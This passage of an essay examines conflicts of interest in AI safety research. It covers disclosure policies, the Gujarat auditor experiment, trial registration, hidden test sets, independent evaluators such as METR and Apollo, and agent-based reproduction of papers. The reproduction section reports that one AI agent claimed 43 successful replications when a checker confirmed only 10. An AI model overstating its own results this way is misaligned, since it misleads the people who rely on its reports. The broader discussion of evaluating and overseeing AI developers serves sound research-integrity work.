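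The 2011 revision of the Public Health Service rule dealt with part of this problem. Researchers must now disclose all interests related to their jobs, and the university decides which ones relate to a particular project, though it still depends on researchers to list them. Because the rule has changed, the inspector general's findings don't show how well universities manage conflicts today. The findings also come from health research, where universities have more practice managing conflicts than in computer science.

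The evidence on undeclared ties to social media companies suggests that it isn't enough for publishers to ask authors about their interests. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* adds that Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who received its grants or fellowships, while a publication database lists only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledge Meta's funding. This is weak evidence of concealment because it compares people with papers, and one recipient may write five papers with the money while another writes none. It is more telling that some authors named a company as their funder and then declared no competing interests in the same article. They had probably misunderstood the question, since people who want to hide a tie don't usually print it.

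### Auditing past papers

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* proposes that journals with established disclosure policies audit their published papers for undeclared interests. For future papers, it suggests asking authors, reviewers and editors about their interests more than once, with clear instructions about what counts. It also suggests that journals share databases of these disclosures, so that researchers don't forget a tie or describe it differently each time. Authors who fail to disclose could face mandatory retraction, and reviewers could be removed from the reviewer pool.

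An audit would still miss many shares in private startups, because there are fewer public records of them than of grants or joint papers. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* acknowledges that journals have few formal ways to check whether a declaration is accurate.

Universities already hold much of the missing information. A journal or conference could ask authors to confirm that their declarations match what they told their universities, and to allow checks on a random sample. This would take little effort and wouldn't require publishing anyone's full disclosure form. It would work less well for authors who don't work at a university or whose university never asked about unfunded research.

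Mandatory retraction seems too harsh. If the professor's figures are accurate but she forgot to declare her shares, retracting the paper would remove a correct result from the literature. A prominent correction would give readers the information they need, and the journal could ask an outsider to repeat the comparison if the conflict were serious. Retraction makes more sense if the results turn out to be unreliable. The threat of retraction could make authors more careful, but it could also discourage them from reporting an old omission.

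The table shows what each rule would mean for the professor if she tested her company's filter against its rivals.

| Rule | Must she disclose her shares? | Who learns about them? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Health Service | Yes, whatever their value | Her university, the funding agency and people who ask | Few alignment papers have this funding |
| NSF | Yes, because they exceed $10,000 and 5% | Her university, and NSF in unusual cases | No public access |
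| Carnegie Mellon | Yes, for sponsored research | University officials and members of joint projects | Other research only case by case |
| University of California policy for NSF projects | Yes, if the project could affect their value | Campus officials | Doesn't cover the university's own shares |
| Stanford's general policy | Yes, whoever pays | University officials | Management plans are confidential |
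| Stanford's presumption against conflicted researchers | Yes, and she needs approval to proceed | University officials and the review board | Only research on people |
| *Nature*, *PNAS* and *Science* | Yes | Editors and readers | Few alignment papers appear there |
| NeurIPS (2025 template) | Yes | Readers of the final paper | Reviewers don't see the declaration |
| ICLR | Optional | Readers, if she mentions them | She decides whether they matter |
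| ICML, ACL and arXiv | No general requirement | Possibly nobody | Readers can't infer anything from silence |

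## Field evidence on safeguards

Disclosure alone would leave the professor free to choose the attacks, tune both filters and decide which results to publish. Stronger safeguards take some of these decisions away from her, or remove her financial reason to prefer one result. Each protects only some stages of a study.

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Registering the plan in advance | Changing the main measure, or stopping early, after seeing results | A weak baseline written into the plan |
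| A hidden test set | Tuning the filter to the test | Many attempts at the same test |
| An outside tester | Favourable choices of attacks, settings and judge | A company's refusal to cooperate |
| Rerunning the published code | Some bugs, lucky runs and misreported numbers | An unfair comparison built into the code |
| Selling the shares or stepping aside | The financial motive | Attachment to the method |

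Few of these safeguards have faced a randomised test in the field. The best one concerned factory pollution.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and they normally choose and pay the auditor. The system already had formal safeguards that required auditors to renew their certification every two years, limited them to three years in a row at the same plant, and allowed them to be decertified for a false report. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

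Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state regulator. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, and nothing from the plant.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits.
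4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 84% of readings were within the legal limit, but repeat measurements found that 56% were. The new system cut this gap from 29 percentage points to about five. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of regulatory action if their true emissions were reported.

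Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant in the new system than at a plant that paid it directly. So the improvement didn't come just from recruiting more honest auditors.

The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants chose them, even with checks, and a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if nobody checked the reports. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began earning bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, but the researchers did not randomise that change.

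The false reports in Gujarat were also mostly deliberate, so an alignment researcher who sincerely believes in her filter might respond less to a bonus for accuracy. She would still have less influence on the result if someone else chose and paid the tester.

### What an alignment version would need

Suppose 40 vendors of safety filters each pay $50,000 (an invented figure) into a fund. The fund assigns each vendor a tester at random, and a second team retests eight of the filters with new attacks. If a retest costs as much as a test, retesting adds $10,000 per vendor. The Gujarat system was also expensive, since the auditor's fee alone was nearly twice the usual price.

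Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes something similar for the leading AI companies, which would pay into a common fund. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, bring the founders together and provide the first money. A common fund would stop a tester from depending on one customer. But the plants in Gujarat had no say in the assignment of auditors, and if AI developers controlled the choice of testers, they could collectively favour lenient ones. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) reports that its member firms arrange outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the firms a good deal of discretion.

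The repeat measurements would be harder to copy in AI safety testing. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same point in the plant with the same technology, usually within a couple of weeks. Two teams testing a safety filter could get different results because they used different automated judges, even if both worked carefully. They would need a common procedure before anyone could fairly tie their pay to whether their results agreed. But if that procedure used a lenient judge, both teams would agree and be wrong, so people would have to check a sample of the answers by hand.

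The Gujarat audits also had the backing of a regulator that could fine a plant or cut off its electricity. A fund for testing filters would have less effect if customers never read the results.

### Registered trials and registered experiments

Registering a study means stating its main measure publicly before anyone knows the results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements, all funded by the same American public institute. They found a significant benefit on the main measure in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) and in two of the 25 published later (8%). None of the earlier trials were registered before publication, while all of the later ones were.

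Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. Ordinary heart care also improved around 2000, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin found little support for two other explanations. Placebo comparisons were about as common before 2000 (60%) as after (64%), and companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made favourable results more likely, if anything.

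The best evidence that registration had an effect comes from measures that investigators in the later trials had not named as their main one. Twelve of the 25 trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the investigators had been free to present that measure as the main one, 12 to 14 trials (48% to 56%) would have looked positive, close to the old rate.

However, 13 of the 25 registered trials received their first funding before the 1997 law that created the registry. Registration may have stopped those investigators from switching measures at the end, but it couldn't have influenced their original plans. The sample is also small, and two successes in 25 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 26%. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a 2024 analysis, found that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment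 on the main measure. The true drop may therefore have been smaller than the observed drop from 57% to 8%.

Registration is easier to cheat in machine learning. An investigator can't secretly run a five-year trial and then register it, but the professor can test her filter in an afternoon and register the plan the next morning. Machine-learning researchers have tried registration mainly in workshops, including two at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021, where reviewers judged plans before the experiments were run. Researchers then had one less reason to hide a failure, because a bad result couldn't affect acceptance. But they took part voluntarily, and a founder with a product to protect might choose not to.

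The professor could make her registration credible by giving an outsider the finished filter, the rival's settings and the analysis plan before the outsider writes the attacks. She couldn't have run the test before registering it because the attacks wouldn't have existed yet. The outsider should also check the rival's settings, since a registered plan can still commit her to an unfair comparison.

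### Hidden tests

A hidden test set works in a similar way, but many developers can use it. The custodian keeps the attacks private and returns only a score, so nobody can train a filter on them. Limiting attempts matters as much as secrecy, because a developer who can submit many variants and see every score can still publish the luckiest one. The custodian could allow one attempt per product, or run a final test on fresh attacks.

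Secrecy also prevents outsiders from inspecting the attacks for mistakes or checking that they resemble real ones, so outsiders have to trust the custodian. OpenAI had access to most of the FrontierMath solutions, which shows why outsiders should ask who else can see a hidden test.

### Testers who need the company's cooperation

Outside testers of the most powerful models can depend on a company's goodwill even if they don't take its money. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, is funded by donations and has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses a large amount of free access to their models. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes acknowledged on METR's behalf that it was "not immune from conflicting incentives". At that time, METR was open to donations from AI company employees if they made up less than half of its funding.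 It has since ruled out donations from employees of the leading companies.

In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR explained that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not count as an audit. All of the work was covered by non-disclosure agreements, and METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

By 2026 METR was publishing more, but it still depended on companies. METR writes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this influenced how it designed the process. It gave companies a "silent exit" option and was fairly reluctant to challenge the redactions they asked for. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note to readers.

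A silent exit could bias the published record even if METR reports everything else accurately. Suppose six companies take part and the two with the worst results leave. Readers would see four reassuring assessments and might conclude that the industry is safer than it is, much as doctors who read only the published antidepressant trials got too favorable a view of the drugs. There is no evidence that this happened. METR may have had little choice, because a company that dislikes the terms can refuse to take part, and four assessments are more informative than none.

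By contrast, Apollo Research, which also evaluates AI models, generally asks for a fair market price for its work, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on the result, as well as other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. These rules remove the most direct incentive to favour a client, but not the hope of another contract, which was also a problem in Gujarat. However, a tester with paying customers can hire more staff and is less exposed to the preferences of a few donors.

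Government testers don't need donors or customers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) brings together nine countries and the European Union, and its participants include the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to UK AISI, the network's first guidance on good practice should make evaluations easier to compare. A Gujarat-style system of repeat tests would require that comparability. But governments have interests too. One of the network's stated aims is to "support confident adoption" of AI, and an official who wants people to adopt AI may prefer reassuring results.

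A government can also legally require developers to grant access. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, welcomed draft EU rules that would entitle the European Commission to a model's weights, its hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. Evaluators with such rights wouldn't need the company's goodwill to run their next test. But these rights cover general-purpose AI models, so they would do little for a customer who wants an independent test of a startup's filter.

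Standards for independence are at an early stage. According to its *Careers* page, METR has contributed to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. Testers know best where companies put pressure on them, but they also have an interest in rules they can already meet. The EU is working on its own requirements. In June, its AI Office was seeking expert advice on how independent and how qualified outside evaluators should be (*Call for participants*, 2026). Judging by METR's experience, standards should cover not only payment but also who can block publication and whether a tester must reveal that a company withdrew.

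### Agents that rerun published experiments

AI agents could make repeat tests much cheaper. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four AI agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and asked them to reproduce one central result from each. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, checked the logs and outputs rather than relying on the agents' own reports.

| What the paper's authors had released | Papers | Share reproduced by the best agent |
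|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

A reproduction attempt cost $12.21 on average, and a confirmed reproduction cost $66. Salunkhe and colleagues drew their sample from a collection of 3,414 papers. Attempting each of those once would cost about $42,000 at the average cost per attempt. The real figure would be higher, because they left out the experiments that need the most computing power. They also didn't use Claude, GPT or Gemini models as agents because of the cost, so these success rates probably understate what the best agents can do.

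A failed attempt is weak evidence about the paper. In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment and got a number outside the accepted range. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether the agent, the hardware, chance or the original paper was responsible. Agents also misjudge their own work. One claimed 43 successes, but the checker confirmed only 10.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, organised a larger reproduction effort in the summer of 2026. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that 1,221 participants and their coding agents examined 2,226 conference papers in 19 days. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers, and every claim in 266 of them. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was false or disputed. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and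 some refutations turned out to be wrong. But the project also found real errors, such as code that optimised something different from what the paper's theory described.

Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) offered $500 in computing credits for the best falsification or negative result. Prizes like this may attract people who want a "scalp", as Sherman and Strang warned about evaluators of crime prevention. The organisers limited the risk by checking the winning entries themselves and requiring entrants for that prize to submit their agents' full records.

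Rerunning an experiment protects fewer stages of research than it may seem to. In at least 58 of the 73 successful attempts in *RECLAIM*, the agent ran the original authors' main program. If the professor tuned her own filter far more carefully than the rival's, an agent that runs her code will reproduce her lead. It would be more useful to have the agent change her decisions, for example by tuning the rival's filter for as long as she tuned hers, writing new attacks and scoring the answers with several judges. A lead that survived most of these changes would deserve much more confidence.

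This takes more judgement than running existing code, and researchers have begun to train agents for it. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday to recreate figures from papers without seeing the originals, within an hour and on a small share of one graphics chip. Faraday often had to design a smaller experiment that still tested the same claim. On average, it scored 6% higher than Claude Opus 4.8 and 8% higher than GPT-5.5, although it used GPT-5.5 to write code. All of the paper's authors work at Inherent, the company that built Faraday, and they also designed the tasks and the automated scoring. They recruited 20 outside researchers to rank attempts, who also preferred Faraday's where the automated scoring had put it ahead.

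Cheap replications also need somewhere to be published. *Position* (2025) argues that machine-learning conferences should have a track for refutations and critiques, because flawed papers that win recognition divert effort from better work. NeurIPS (2026) has moved in this direction by inviting papers that try to reproduce published claims, including those that succeed. If journals published only refutations, people checking a founder's claims would have a reason to look for faults and ignore successes.

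### Removing the stake

If the professor sells her shares before she tests the filter, they no longer give her a financial stake in the result. Selling soon after she publishes would be worse than keeping them, because her paper could raise the price she gets. But she may not find a buyer for shares in a young private company, so she might have to give them up, as Hendrycks did. Even without the shares, she would still be attached to her invention.

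Stepping aside is easier when other people can do the work. Apollo Research keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. In a university laboratory, the people who take over may be the professor's students, who depend on her for references. An outside analyst would be more independent and could score the answers blind and write up the results, but the professor would still have chosen the attacks and tuned the rival.

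Another possibility is to change how employees are paid. AI companies pay much of their employees' salaries in shares, which would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. The 2024 essay *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* proposes paying cash to those who judge whether a new model is safe to release, so that they would not lose a lot of money by raising an alarm.

Readers raised several objections in the comments:

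- An alarm is more convincing if the person raising it loses money by doing so. The reply was that a company should act on the size of the risk, and that a system which relies on personal sacrifice is already broken.
- Cash is expensive. One reader estimated that replacing the shares of 1,000 engineers and researchers would cost $600 million a year. Another pointed out that few employees evaluate risks. For 50 evaluators, the same estimate gives $30 million.
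- A company would have to define who counts as a risk evaluator, which would make it harder for people to move between roles. Leaders who make the final decision might keep their shares.

Paying people in cash instead of shares still leaves a financial motive, since an employee who angers the company can lose their salary. The only data in favour of cash come from Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado's study of medical trials, which linked favourable results to shares but not to personal fees. The study could barely separate the effect of shares from that of company funding.

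A university could do something similar by paying the professor a fixed sum for her filter. She would no longer gain from a high valuation, but the university would have to guess what the filter was worth before anyone had tested it properly.

### The case against strict rules

In three essays in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015, the cardiologist Lisa Rosenbaum argued that suspicion of doctors' ties to companies had gone further than the evidence justified. She thought critics counted the harms of these ties but neglected the treatments that had come out of them. She also argued that strict rules could exclude the people who knew most about a subject, and that distrust could shame honest researchers into giving up useful work.

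Three former senior editors of the same journal, Robert Steinbrook, Jerome Kassirer and Marcia Angell, replied in *The BMJ*. They compared medical authors to judges, who must step aside from a case in which they have a financial interest even if nobody can prove it would sway them. The comparison fits review articles better than it fits work on new alignment methods. A court can usually find another judge, and a journal can usually find another author for a review article, but there may be only one group that understands a new alignment method well.

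Rosenbaum's concern about expertise therefore applies most clearly to invention and early testing. If a university barred inventors from owning shares, the professor might leave for industry, where fewer rules would apply to her, or she might publish the code and move on to other work. Customers who need somebody to install and update the filter would then have nobody to buy it from. Nobody knows how often this would happen. An outsider can run the final comparison with rival products with little loss of expertise, provided the professor can explain how to set up her filter.

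Suspicion also hurts honest founders. Suppose half of all founders exaggerate their filters' performance by four percentage points and the other half report it accurately. Readers who can't tell them apart might subtract two points from every reported figure. They would then rate an honest founder's filter at 88% when it stops 90% of attacks, and they would still overrate the exaggerators' filters by two points. An outside test would correct both errors, so honest founders have a reason to want one.

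The fee could still keep smaller competitors out. A $50,000 fee is minor for a company that has raised $40 million, but it could be a quarter of the budget of two graduate students with a better filter. A testing fund could instead charge in proportion to sales and test the students' filter for free.
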